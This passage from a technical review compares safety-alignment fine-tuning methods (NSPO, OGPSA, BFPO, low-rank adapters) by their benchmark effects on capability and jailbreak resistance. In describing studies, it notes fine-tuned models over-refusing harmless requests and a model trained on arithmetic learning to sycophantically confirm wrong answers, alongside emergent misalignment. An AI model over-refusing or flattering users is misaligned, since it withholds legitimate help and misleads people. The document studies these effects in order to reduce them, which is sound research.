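Niu and colleagues put the largest drop at 2.67%, which doesn't match their own results. Llama's AlpacaEval score fell by 2.92 points, or 3.04% of its original value. Its OlympiadBench score fell by a larger percentage, 12%, but the original score was so low that this was only 0.7 points. Their broader description is accurate, since every drop in the table except the one on AlpacaEval is smaller than 1 point.

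The AlpacaEval drop is more than twice the combined uncertainty of the two scores, so it is probably real. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to one from an older model, Alpaca-7B. More refusals, stiffer prose or worse answers could each lower that rate. Measuring over-refusal would help identify the cause, but none of the 14 benchmarks does so.

Some of the capability tests are also close to the reference data. The mathematics examples in K came from the GSM8K dataset, the common-sense examples from the project behind AlpacaEval, and the coding examples from a collection of problems on LeetCode, a site that LiveCodeBench also draws on. Good scores on these tests are weak evidence that NSPO preserves abilities the sample missed. MMLU and SuperGPQA are better evidence because they cover subjects such as law and medicine, and NSPO barely changed either score.

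### Comparison with methods that use more data

The figures below are averages over the seven safety benchmarks and the seven capability benchmarks, with every benchmark weighted equally.

| Method | Llama: attack success | Llama: change in capability | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: change in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.7% | – | 10.7% | – |
| DPO on safety labels | 4.3% | −4.7 points | 11.3% | −0.4 points |
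| W-DOOR | 6.3% | −2.8 points | 3.8% | −16.4 points |
| BFPO | 6.7% | +0.6 points | 8.0% | +0.3 points |
| NSPO | 3.1% | −0.6 points | 3.2% | +0.2 points |

Direct preference optimisation on the safety labels barely reduced Qwen's general ability, but it didn't make Qwen safer either. W-DOOR, which trains on safe answers while pushing down the probability of harmful ones, made Qwen nearly as safe as NSPO did but cut its GSM8K score from 81.65 to 57.85. That comparison is the best sign that NSPO avoids a real tax on Qwen, since W-DOOR's similar safety gain came with a large loss of ability.

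BFPO kept capability about as well as NSPO, and slightly better on Llama, without any projection. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, train on pairs of answers with labels for both helpfulness and safety. For each pair, training adjusts how strongly the model prefers the more helpful answer, relative to the original model, towards a target:

target = (1.5 × S₁ − 0.5 × S₂ − α) / τ

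S₁ is 1 if the more helpful answer is safe and 0 otherwise, S₂ is the same for the less helpful answer, and α and τ are constants. With α = 0 and τ = 1, the target is 1.5 when only the more helpful answer is safe, 1 when both are safe, 0 when neither is, and −0.5 when only the less helpful answer is safe. The model therefore learns to prefer helpful answers unless they are harmful.

In BFPO, Zhang and colleagues mix equal amounts of safety and helpfulness data, so the model practises general skills throughout training, much as it does with replay. NSPO uses ordinary tasks only once, to build K, and its reinforcement learning uses only safety data. NSPO's clearest advantage over BFPO here is in safety. BFPO even raised Llama's attack success rate on ALERT, a set of adversarial prompts, from 3.81% to 7.22%.

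### A penalty instead of a projection

Niu and colleagues tested how much the projection itself contributes by training the same models with GRPO alone, with GRPO plus the usual divergence penalty, and with NSPO. GRPO alone made the models safe but significantly reduced general capability. Adding the penalty prevented most of that loss but also much of the safety gain. NSPO came close to GRPO alone on safety and to GRPO with the penalty on general capability.

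One likely reason is that the penalty applies to the training prompts, and here most of those are prompts on which the model's answers should change. The projection restricts only how the update affects ordinary inputs, so it does not directly limit the answers that should change.

The comparison would be stronger with results at several penalty strengths, like Lin and colleagues' curves of skill against reward. Niu and colleagues give the penalty's weight as 0.1 in their description of the experiments but as 0.001 in their list of settings, a hundredfold difference. A weight between these two, or below both, might give a better trade-off than the one they tested.

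Training is also faster with the projection than with the penalty. A training step on Llama took 85 seconds with NSPO, 108 seconds with GRPO and the penalty, and 81 seconds with GRPO alone. The penalty probably adds time because it requires running the original model as well. NSPO used slightly more memory than either GRPO setup, at about 72 gigabytes.

### Sample size and eigenvalue threshold

A larger reference sample should protect more abilities but leave less room for the safety update. Niu and colleagues report this trade-off for samples of about 500 to 2,000 examples. Their detailed results for Qwen support it only in part:

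| Reference examples | Average attack success (six benchmarks) | Average capability (seven benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.1% | 58.8 |
| 1,024 | 4.9% | 59.3 |
| 1,536 | 4.8% | 59.4 |
| 2,048 | 4.5% | 59.2 |

Going from 512 to 1,024 examples raised capability by about half a point and made the model slightly less safe, as expected. Beyond that, capability levelled off and safety improved a little. These differences are close to the measurement noise. Niu and colleagues appear to list one trained model twice. The two entries have identical scores on all seven capability tests, but the attack success rate on JailbreakBench's 100 prompts is 2% in one and 4% in the other. That discrepancy accounts for most of the 0.35-point difference between the two averages.

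The eigenvalue threshold has a similar role. A higher threshold lets safety training use directions that ordinary inputs rely on more, which gives it more freedom but protects general ability less. When Niu and colleagues lowered the threshold on Qwen from 0.05 to 0.0005, the average attack success rate rose from 4.2% to 4.7% and average capability rose by 0.2 points. Both changes are in the expected direction but tiny for a hundredfold change in the threshold.

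The two settings also interact. KKᵀ is a sum over all the reference inputs, so doubling the sample roughly doubles its eigenvalues unless the developer divides by the number of inputs. With a fixed threshold, a larger sample then protects more directions, even if the new examples are no more varied than the old ones.

The choice of reference tasks made little difference on Qwen. Niu and colleagues recommend mixing common sense, mathematics and coding, and that mixture gave the highest average capability, but by only 0.01 points over common sense alone or mathematics alone. With mathematics as the only reference data, Qwen's coding score was 24.45, slightly above the original model's 24.07. Perhaps ordinary tasks rely on mostly the same directions, so a modest sample could protect abilities it doesn't cover. Or perhaps this training posed little risk to Qwen's coding ability anyway. The same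 test on Llama would be more informative, because DPO on the safety labels cut Llama's coding score from 13.37 to 10.71.

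## Safety gradients with the capability part removed

Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), a 2026 method from Sun, Zhang and colleagues, limits changes to the model's error on a few hundred ordinary examples, whereas NSPO limits changes to the activations that ordinary inputs produce. OGPSA finds the weight changes that would alter that error fastest and removes those directions from every safety update. Sun and colleagues tested it with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and the two in sequence.

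### Building the update

OGPSA adds four steps to ordinary safety training:

1. Choose small sets of ordinary tasks. The main experiments use 200 examples from UltraFeedback for helpfulness and 200 from HaluEval for truthfulness.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's error on a batch from each set.
3. Convert the gradients into directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, using the Gram–Schmidt process. It scales the first gradient to length 1, subtracts from the second whatever lies along the first, and scales what remains. If almost nothing remains, it drops the second gradient.
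4. At each training step, subtract the safety gradient's components along these directions.

With two directions u₁ and u₂, a safety gradient g and a step size η, the update is

new weights = old weights − η(g − ⟨g, u₁⟩u₁ − ⟨g, u₂⟩u₂)

where the angle brackets stand for an inner product. The gradients change as the weights move, so OGPSA rebuilds the directions every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning and every 5 steps in DPO.

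Suppose a model with three weights has a helpfulness gradient of (2, 0, 0), a truthfulness gradient of (1, 3, 0) and a safety gradient of (−1, 2, 4). Scaling the helpfulness gradient to length 1 gives the first direction, (1, 0, 0). Subtracting the part of the truthfulness gradient along that direction leaves (0, 3, 0), which scales to the second direction, (0, 1, 0). The safety gradient's components along these two directions are −1 and 2, and removing them leaves (0, 0, 4).

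Sun and colleagues prove that this is the fastest way to improve safety within the constraints. Let v be any direction of length 1 at right angles to all the reference gradients, and split g into a part inside the capability subspace and a part outside it, g = g_in + g_out. The safety error changes along v at the rate

⟨g, v⟩ = ⟨g_in, v⟩ + ⟨g_out, v⟩ = ⟨g_out, v⟩

because v has no component inside the subspace. This rate can't go below minus the length of g_out, and it reaches that value only when v points directly away from g_out, which is the direction OGPSA takes. The proof is first-order, and it doesn't say how long g_out is, so the fastest permitted improvement may still be slow.

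The proof also assumes plain gradient steps, but the example commands in Sun, Zhang and colleagues' *OGPSA* code repository use AdamW, a version of Adam. OGPSA's published algorithm projects only the gradient, so the rescaling problem described for NSPO arises here too. *PMOPD* (2026), which trains one model to imitate several teachers, deals with the same problem in another optimiser, Adafactor, by projecting the update again after the optimiser has rescaled it.

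### Origins in continual learning

The idea comes from continual learning, which studies how a network can learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced GEM, a method that stores examples from each old task and computes a gradient for each of those tasks at every step. Two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative. If the new task's gradient conflicts with any old task's gradient, GEM replaces it with the nearest gradient that conflicts with none of them. Otherwise, GEM leaves it unchanged.

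OGPSA removes the shared component whether it hurts or helps. The table shows the first-order change in each error per unit of step size under both rules in the three-weight example, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Rule | Gradient used | Safety error | Helpfulness error | Truthfulness error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | (−1, 2, 4) | −21 | +2 | −5 |
| OGPSA | (0, 0, 4) | −16 | 0 | 0 |
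| GEM | (0, 2, 4) | −20 | 0 | −6 |

Here OGPSA gives up the gain in truthfulness and a fifth of the safety improvement that GEM keeps. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) raises the same objection to orthogonal projection in general, that it rules out further improvement on old tasks. GEM allows such improvement. In its own experiments, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits in 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the data, learning later tasks had raised accuracy on earlier ones by 5 points on average with GEM and lowered it by 8 with ordinary training.

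SAVeR², the method for reasoning models from Sun, Liu and colleagues, uses GEM's one-sided rule with a single reasoning gradient. A severe conflict can still remove most of the safety gradient, so SAVeR² selects the reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety gradient. This keeps more of the safety signal, but it leaves out the examples on which safety training would harm performance most, so the remaining examples may understate the tax.

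OGPSA's closest predecessor, *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019), also applies Gram–Schmidt to gradients from earlier tasks. It uses gradients of the network's outputs because the gradient of the error is close to zero on examples the network already handles well. OGPSA uses gradients of the error and scales them to length 1, so a reference set that the model already handles almost perfectly could contribute a direction that is mostly noise.

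Other methods compute the protected directions from activations. For a weight matrix with input vector x, the gradient from one example is the outer product of an error vector and x, so every row of the gradient is a multiple of x. If the error vector is (2, −1) and the input is (1, 3), the rows are (2, 6) and (−1, −3). *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) therefore finds the main directions of the old tasks' activations in each layer, keeps enough of them to account for a chosen share of the activations' total squared length, and removes those directions from later gradients.

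NSPO is closer to this method than to OGPSA. One practical difference is that OGPSA needs far more memory per direction. Each of its directions has as many entries as the model has weights, while a direction in activation space has a few thousand. For a model with 7 billion weights, one OGPSA direction takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per entry.

### Results on Qwen and Llama

Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. They first fine-tuned each model on refusals written by GPT-4o-mini, then used DPO to make it prefer those refusals to unsafe answers. The table shows the scores after both stages, with and without OGPSA. Higher scores are better.

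| Test | Qwen: original | Qwen: no projection | Qwen: OGPSA | Llama: original | Llama: no projection | Llama: OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (harmful requests refused) | 65.50 | 92.50 | 90.50 | 88.50 | 87.00 | 91.50 |
| WildChat (toxic requests refused) | 16.00 | 65.80 | 63.60 | 15.80 | 59.40 | 45.80 |
| Stereotype (biased requests refused) | 96.74 | 99.62 | 100.00 | 89.85 | 72.61 | 88.12 |
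| StrongReject (resistance to jailbreaks) | 44.83 | 95.53 | 97.14 | 56.59 | 99.87 | 94.48 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.33 | 0.53 | 3.03 | 1.90 | 0.28 | 3.28 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.18 | 30.98 | 31.31 | 22.90 | 26.94 | 27.95 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 | 71.07 | 69.00 | 70.00 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 | 67.28 | 43.25 | 57.67 |
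| HHH (choosing the better answer) | 88.77 | 88.36 | 88.98 | 86.61 | 84.53 | 84.98 |
| AdvGLUE (adversarially worded text) | 77.55 | 66.92 | 72.35 | 46.30 | 34.51 | 43.73 |

On Qwen, OGPSA prevented nearly all of the loss on IFEval and SimpleQA and about half of the loss on AdvGLUE, with almost no reduction in safety. On MMLU, the model did worse with OGPSA than without it, but the difference may be noise. Sun and colleagues give no error bars, but all their MMLU scores are consistent with a sample of 1,400 questions, which would give each score a sampling error of about 1.2 points.

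Llama recovered only partially. Training without projection lowered its IFEval score by 24 points, and OGPSA prevented 14 points of that loss. Llama also refused fewer of the toxic WildChat requests with OGPSA. Its GPQA and SimpleQA scores ended above the original model's, but the original scored below the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA's four-option questions, so the GPQA gain is weak evidence of better scientific knowledge.

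The drop on SimpleQA without projection could also come partly from over-refusal. XSTest's harmless requests that look dangerous would help detect this, but Sun and colleagues used only its harmful requests.

OGPSA looks best when compared with other remedies. The next table gives plain averages over the four safety tests and the six capability tests. Replay mixed in 10,000 general examples from UltraFeedback.

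| Method | Qwen: safety | Qwen: capability | Llama: safety | Llama: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.8 | 56.9 | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| No projection | 88.4 | 51.8 | 79.7 | 43.1 |
| OGPSA | 87.8 | 55.0 | 80.0 | 47.9 |
| Replay | 73.7 | 54.1 | 69.2 | 48.0 |
| Model averaging | 77.6 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 48.2 |

Replay and averaging preserved about as much capability as OGPSA but gave up much more of the safety gain. Low-rank adapters, which a later section covers, lost more capability. The comparison tests replay at only one mixing ratio, which is its main weakness, since a smaller share of general data might have kept more of the safety gain.

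OGPSA also helped smaller Qwen models. In the 0.5-billion-parameter version, DPO alone lowered the IFEval score from 22.55 to 16.08, while DPO with OGPSA's projection lowered it only to 22.37. In the 3-billion-parameter version, DPO alone lowered the score by only 2.2 points, and OGPSA prevented 0.4 points of that loss.

### The headline average

Sun and colleagues summarise all ten tests in an "average gain", which rises from 33.98% to 42.74% on Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% on Llama when they add OGPSA. This average is a poor measure of the alignment tax because it combines safety gains with capability losses. It is also the mean of each test's percentage change relative to the original model, so tests with low starting scores dominate.

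Qwen originally refused 16% of WildChat's toxic requests and refused 65.8% after training without projection, a relative rise of 311%. That test alone contributes 31.1 points of the 33.98-point average gain. Because the average mixes safety and capability scores, a model can lose 12 points on IFEval and still show a large gain.

SimpleQA dominates the comparison between training with and without OGPSA. On Qwen, the SimpleQA score was only 2.5 percentage points higher with OGPSA, but because the original score was just 3.33%, this accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8-point rise in the average gain. The 12-point difference on IFEval accounts for 1.9. On Llama, SimpleQA contributes 15.8 points to a total rise of 13.2, so the other nine tests together lowered the average, mostly because of WildChat.

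### Dependence on the reference data

Sun and colleagues varied the reference data on Qwen, testing supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO separately:

| Protected directions | DPO: SimpleQA | DPO: IFEval | DPO: HHH | SFT: SimpleQA | SFT: IFEval | SFT: HHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.57 | 63.22 | 87.52 | 0.79 | 57.30 | 88.34 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.94 | 62.48 | 88.74 | 1.16 | 58.04 | 87.50 |
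| Truthfulness only | 3.17 | 61.74 | 87.54 | 3.70 | 62.85 | 87.92 |
| Both sets, one averaged gradient | 3.28 | 61.00 | 89.21 | 3.49 | 63.40 | 88.74 |
| Both sets, two directions | 3.35 | 63.40 | 90.68 | 3.61 | 63.03 | 87.07 |
| Both sets, never refreshed | 1.50 | 60.81 | 88.98 | 1.02 | 58.04 | 89.57 |

The clearest result is on SimpleQA, where truthfulness data restored most or all of the lost accuracy in both kinds of training, while helpfulness data barely changed it. This supports the view that OGPSA protects what its reference data represents. The choice of reference data matters for anyone reusing the code, because the repository's example command for DPO lists only the helpfulness set.

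The pattern is less consistent in supervised fine-tuning, where truthfulness data protected IFEval much better than helpfulness data did, even though IFEval tests instruction following, which sounds closer to helpfulness. When Sun and colleagues replaced both sets with 200 mathematics problems from GSM8K, SimpleQA still recovered to 3.44 and IFEval partly recovered to 60.63. A dataset's label is therefore an unreliable guide to what it protects. Perhaps GSM8K and HaluEval both protect a general habit of answering questions directly, which training on refusals would otherwise weaken.

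Using two separate directions worked better than using one averaged gradient in DPO, but not in supervised fine-tuning, where the averaged gradient did slightly better on IFEval and HHH. Small differences may not be reliable, because what appears to be the same fine-tuning setup scores 89.97 on HHH in the main results and 87.07 in these tests.

Adding more examples to the two sets made little difference. With DPO, SimpleQA stayed between 3.24 and 3.37 for 50 to 200 examples per set, while IFEval moved between 61.18 and 64.33 without a clear trend. This makes sense because each set contributes a single gradient regardless of its size. More examples make that gradient less noisy but add no new protected directions. In NSPO, by contrast, a more varied sample can protect more directions.

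The last row of the table shows that a fixed basis becomes outdated during training. When Sun and colleagues computed the directions only once, at the start, the SimpleQA score fell about as much as it did with no projection. This comparison may slightly overstate the effect of an outdated basis, because each refresh draws new batches from the reference sets, so a fixed basis is also computed from fewer examples.

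Refreshing more often can reduce capability. In DPO, refreshing every 2 steps instead of every 5 lowered IFEval from 63.40 to 59.89 but raised StrongReject from 72.64 to 80.59. The safety gain is surprising, since a projection can only reduce the first-order safety improvement at a given step size. Removing an easy shared direction, such as a preference for a certain style of answer, may keep the DPO error high for longer, so that training continues to change the model along directions specific to safety.

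Sun and colleagues don't report how much of the safety gradient OGPSA removes, and they leave measurements of gradient conflict, which would directly test the proposed mechanism, to future work. Two directions are a tiny part of a space with 7 billion dimensions, so removing them should matter only if safety gradients consistently have a component along them. Removing two random directions instead would be a useful control.

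### Training cost

Rebuilding the basis requires extra gradient computations. With 10,000 safety examples and batches of 128, three passes of supervised fine-tuning take about 234 steps and one pass of DPO takes about 78. At the published intervals, that means 8 rebuilds during fine-tuning and 16 during DPO.

If every refresh used all 400 reference examples, OGPSA would process 3,200 extra examples during fine-tuning, about 11% of the 30,000 that training already uses. In DPO it would process 6,400 extra, or 64%. Smaller reference batches would reduce this overhead. Replay with equal amounts of general and safety data adds 100% in both stages, so OGPSA adds less, but its overhead in DPO isn't necessarily negligible.

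### Protecting alignment while training ability

The same projection can also be used in the other direction, to remove the part of a capability gradient that would affect alignment. A developer might want this because fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misbehave broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies the projection to the user's task gradient only when that gradient conflicts with the alignment gradient, then adds a multiple of the alignment gradient to the update.

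*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient projection with simpler methods in two experiments. The first trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice while trying to keep it aligned on other subjects, using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. A KL penalty on those examples and DPO gave the best trade-offs between learning the medical task and staying aligned, ahead of gradient projection. Mixing the examples into training made the model slightly less aligned. Giving them more weight improved alignment but interfered with the medical task.

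In the second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, a user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. The model got better at mathematics but also learned to confirm wrong answers. To prevent this, the researchers used examples in which an assistant corrects false claims about capital cities.

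Gradient projection had the best combination of mathematical ability and resistance to sycophancy in this experiment, but its lead over the KL penalty is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals over six training runs were wide. Across both experiments, Azarbal and colleagues conclude that the simple KL penalty outperformed more sophisticated methods.

The penalty plausibly does well because it limits changes in all of the model's output probabilities on the sample examples, even after many steps, while projection preserves the model's error on particular sample answers only to first order. Azarbal and colleagues add, in reply to a comment, that their alignment answers came from sources other than the model. Training on them taught the model that dataset's patterns, whereas the penalty tied it to its own earlier behaviour.

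The results also depended heavily on the choice of alignment data. Only corrections about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on questions about greatest common divisors. This is the same difficulty as choosing OGPSA's reference data, except that here the developer has to anticipate where alignment might fail.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found that a KL penalty prevented broad misalignment but made a model worse at learning an arithmetic task that required unusual behaviour. They applied the penalty to the new task's data, where the model's answers had to change, while Azarbal and colleagues applied it to separate alignment data.

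Selective replay was the best overall method that Kaczér and colleagues tested. After filtering out refusals, they mixed in general examples that an aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did. They didn't test gradient projection. Sun, Zhang and colleagues compared OGPSA with general data that they hadn't selected this way, and didn't test a separate KL penalty on the reference examples. Selective replay and the KL penalty would both be stronger baselines for OGPSA.

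## Low-rank adapters and the search for a separate safety subspace

NSPO and OGPSA estimate which directions to protect, then project each update away from them. Low-rank adapters might achieve a similar separation without either step. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained adapters on refusals alone, with no general-purpose data. They concluded that this training places safety in a subspace largely orthogonal to the main directions of the model's existing weights.

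### How an adapter changes the weights

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

new matrix = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter adjusts 65,536.

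Suppose a rank-1 adapter has a scaling factor of 1, where B is the column (2, −1) and A is the row (0, 1). Their product has rows (0, 2) and (0, −1). It adds nothing to the output for the input (3, 0), but it shifts the output for (3, 1) by (2, −1). The adapter's effect depends only on the part of the input that lies along A's row, and the adapter can move the output only along B's column.

### Training on refusals alone

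Mou and colleagues used about 4,000 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals), each paired with a safe answer. They compared a rank-8 adapter with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and with full fine-tuning plus 12,000 general examples. The table gives their results for supervised fine-tuning. The WildJailbreak column shows the attack success rate, so lower is better. MT-Bench rates conversations out of 10, and HumanEval tests coding.

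| Model and training | WildJailbreak | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.05% | 7.65 | 70.43 | 71.2 | 80.94 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 6.64 | 67.22 | 60.4 | 79.69 |
| Full, with general data | 16.25% | 6.80 | 68.84 | 61.4 | 79.94 |
| Adapter, safety data only | 7.80% | 7.64 | 69.47 | 70.2 | 81.16 |
| Llama3.1-8B, original | 18.30% | 7.43 | 54.48 | 45.8 | 68.63 |
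| Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 6.06 | 9.34 | 32.6 | 66.28 |
| Full, with general data | 15.30% | 7.10 | 63.41 | 42.0 | 64.63 |
| Adapter, safety data only | 0.45% | 7.31 | 53.49 | 45.6 | 68.40 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 56.70% | 6.55 | 56.81 | 10.0 | 40.24 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.00% | 3.08 | 6.25 | 0.4 | 38.96 |
| Full, with general data | 29.35% | 5.83 | 55.50 | 14.4 | 39.85 |
| Adapter, safety data only | 7.15% | 6.20 | 53.36 | 12.6 | 40.21 |

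The comparison is cleanest for Llama because the adapter and full fine-tuning on safety data both stopped nearly all the attacks. The adapter lowered the MATH-500 score by 0.2 points, while full fine-tuning lowered it by 13.2.

On Qwen, full fine-tuning made the model safer than the adapter did, so some of the adapter's advantage in mathematics could come from improving safety less. That can't explain all of it, because when Mou and colleagues trained all of Qwen's weights with DPO on the same safety data, the model was easier to attack than with the fine-tuned adapter (15.95% against 7.80%) and scored lower on MATH-500 (66.4 against 70.2).

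The adapter's alignment tax was small but not always negligible. Mistral lost 3.5 points on MMLU, or 6% of its original score, and 5% of its MT-Bench rating. Qwen2.5-14B, which performed best at rank 16, lost 3.8 points on MATH-500.

The low MMLU scores after full fine-tuning probably have little to do with lost knowledge. Llama and Mistral scored below 10%, well below what guessing would give. Mou and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that these models often refused harmless requests. Their scoring script also accepted an answer only if it began with the correct letter, which may be why Llama's score rose by 9 points when they added general examples to the safety data. At least part of the drop that the adapter prevented was therefore due to over-refusal and changes in answer format.

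### Measuring overlap with the original weights

To explain the results, Mou and colleagues compared the directions that matter to the original weights with those that matter to the safety update. They used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as

W = USVᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular input directions. S lists how strongly the matrix amplifies each one, and the columns of U are the resulting output directions. For the rank-1 adapter above, the only input direction with any effect is (0, 1).

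They compared the eight strongest input directions of each original matrix with the eight strongest of the change that training made to it. They measured overlap as the largest cosine among the 64 pairs. For each model, they reported the five highest overlaps across the matrices in every layer, which were typically below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

The measure covers only the main directions of the weights, though abilities may also depend on weaker ones. In most of Llama3.1-8B's matrices, it covers the top 8 of 4,096 directions. The paper's derivation of non-interference assumes that the original matrix has almost no effect on inputs along the safety directions. A low overlap with the top eight doesn't establish that.

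A separate measurement supports the adapter more directly. Mou and colleagues ran 400 harmless and jailbreak prompts through each model and measured how far training had moved the activations at the last token. Compared with full fine-tuning, the adapter moved them less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks, even though it changed the weights more in most layers. This is the pattern a developer wants from a safety update, and measuring it doesn't require deciding which weight directions are important.

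### How much overlap chance would produce

Low overlap alone doesn't show that safety is special, because random directions in a wide model are nearly orthogonal. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, and the largest of 64 such cosines is usually around 0.04. Llama3.1-8B has nearly 200 matrices with inputs of this size, for a total of about 12,000 cosines. If the adapter's directions were random, the largest of these would be about 0.06, so an overlap just below 0.1 is not much higher than chance.

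Adapters can also look random because of how they are initialized. By default, A starts as random numbers and B as zeros, so the first training step changes only B. The input directions of BA always lie in the span of A's rows. If A changes little during training, which is plausible at a low learning rate, the adapter keeps responding to nearly random directions regardless of what it has learned. So even if the contrast with full fine-tuning is real, it may be due more to adapters than to safety.

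Mou and colleagues partly addressed this by training a finance adapter and a coding adapter for Llama3.1-8B, on 4,000 examples each. The safety adapter had the lowest overlap of the three and did the least damage to general capability. Chance should affect all three equally, so this is better evidence that refusal training is different. But refusals are repetitive, and a model might learn them with a smaller change to A than it needs for finance. The study did not include an adapter trained to give some other stock reply unrelated to safety, which would help separate these explanations, or a comparison with random directions.

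The measure is also fragile, since the overlap rose substantially when they compared more directions than the adapter's rank. A rank-8 adapter has only eight input directions with any effect, so the update does nothing along the extra ones. Taking the largest cosine gives these extra directions the same weight as the ones that change the model's behaviour.

### Adapters that lost more ability than full fine-tuning

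Sun and colleagues tested adapters as a competing method to OGPSA and got much worse results. The table compares adapters with full training after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), after DPO, and after both in sequence.

| Training | Llama3.1-8B: IFEval | GPQA | MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B: IFEval | GPQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.28 | 22.90 | 71.07 | 64.33 | 34.18 | 73.50 |
| SFT, full | 57.12 | 24.58 | 70.00 | 57.30 | 34.18 | 72.00 |
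| SFT, adapter | 51.20 | 24.92 | 69.07 | 51.39 | 32.83 | 71.50 |
| DPO, full | 41.22 | 23.57 | 66.21 | 63.22 | 31.31 | 73.43 |
| DPO, adapter | 58.99 | 21.72 | 69.64 | 61.55 | 31.14 | 73.36 |
| SFT then DPO, full | 43.25 | 26.94 | 69.00 | 51.94 | 30.98 | 72.14 |
| SFT then DPO, adapter | 16.82 | 10.27 | 61.21 | 29.39 | 21.04 | 64.79 |

After both stages, Llama's adapter had cut the IFEval score from 67.28 to 16.82, three-quarters of the original. Full training lost about a third. The two studies used the same Llama and Qwen models, so the difference must come from the training or the tests:

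| | Mou and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data | About 4,000 jailbreak prompts | 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF |
| Adapter rank | 8 | Not reported |
| Adapter learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Stages | SFT or DPO | SFT, DPO, or both in sequence |
| Test of following instructions | MT-Bench | IFEval |

The two studies' results differ less than they appear to. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the adapters lowered MMLU scores by about 2 points in Sun and colleagues' experiments and by about 1 point on the same two models in Mou and colleagues'. The conflict comes mainly from IFEval and the second stage of training, each of which only one study included.

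Adding the second stage looks like the biggest factor. On Llama, the adapter lost 16 points on IFEval with supervised fine-tuning and 8 with DPO, but 50 with both. DPO trained the model to prefer refusals that the first stage had already taught it to write, which may have spread refusals to ordinary questions. Llama's 10% on GPQA, again far below chance, suggests that it often gave no usable answer. But after both stages Llama refused only 58% of requests for biased content, down from 90% originally, which doesn't fit this explanation and shows that it wasn't simply refusing everything.

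Training in several rounds isn't harmful in itself. Mou and colleagues split their 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and trained on one group at a time. After the third round, Llama's adapters had cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 18.30% to 1.50%, while its MATH-500 score was unchanged and its MMLU score had fallen by less than a point. But every round used supervised fine-tuning, and the three together used no more data than the single run.

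The tenfold difference in learning rate is another plausible cause. A higher rate lets an adapter's weights change more, and Mou and colleagues warn that a rate set too high causes catastrophic forgetting in full fine-tuning. The data may also matter, because jailbreak prompts are often long and strangely worded, so a model can learn to refuse them without becoming more likely to refuse plain questions. Repeating the two-stage experiment at the lower rate, with both datasets, would show how much the learning rate and the data each contribute.

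### Rank-1 adapters on reasoning models

A third study had good results with a learning rate closer to Sun and colleagues' rate. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained adapters for three DeepSeek reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They used a rate of 0.00005 for ten passes on DirectRefusal, the dataset of short refusals behind the 31-point loss described earlier.

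Rank-1 adapters made these models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while accuracy on mathematics, science and coding stayed close to the original, with slight drops in some cases, such as the 14B model's coding. Adapting only 16 middle layers out of 48 worked nearly as well as adapting all of them, and better than adapting early or late layers.

The study also helps explain the damage from full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman note that a common coding test starts each answer for the model, which inflates the score of the fully fine-tuned version because it would otherwise often refuse. Some of the "safety tax" on reasoning is therefore refusal of harmless problems, as one might expect from the terse training data.

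They offer a different explanation from orthogonality to the weights. Their theory uses a simple linear model that first learns a base task and then a safety task. They assume that the two tasks use orthogonal input directions, yet full fine-tuning still forgets the base task completely. The safety data contains a little noise along the base task's directions, and with enough training the model removes the weights that respond to it. An adapter has too few directions to do this. If its rank is just high enough for the safety task, it spends all of its capacity there. Any spare rank goes to erasing the base task's strongest directions, which gives

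error on the base task ≤ C × (spare rank / intrinsic dimension of the base task)

plus a term that vanishes as the noise does. C is the error of a model that has learned nothing, and the intrinsic dimension measures how evenly the base task spreads over many directions. With a spare rank of 3, the limit is 3% of C for a task of intrinsic dimension 100 and 60% for one of dimension 5.

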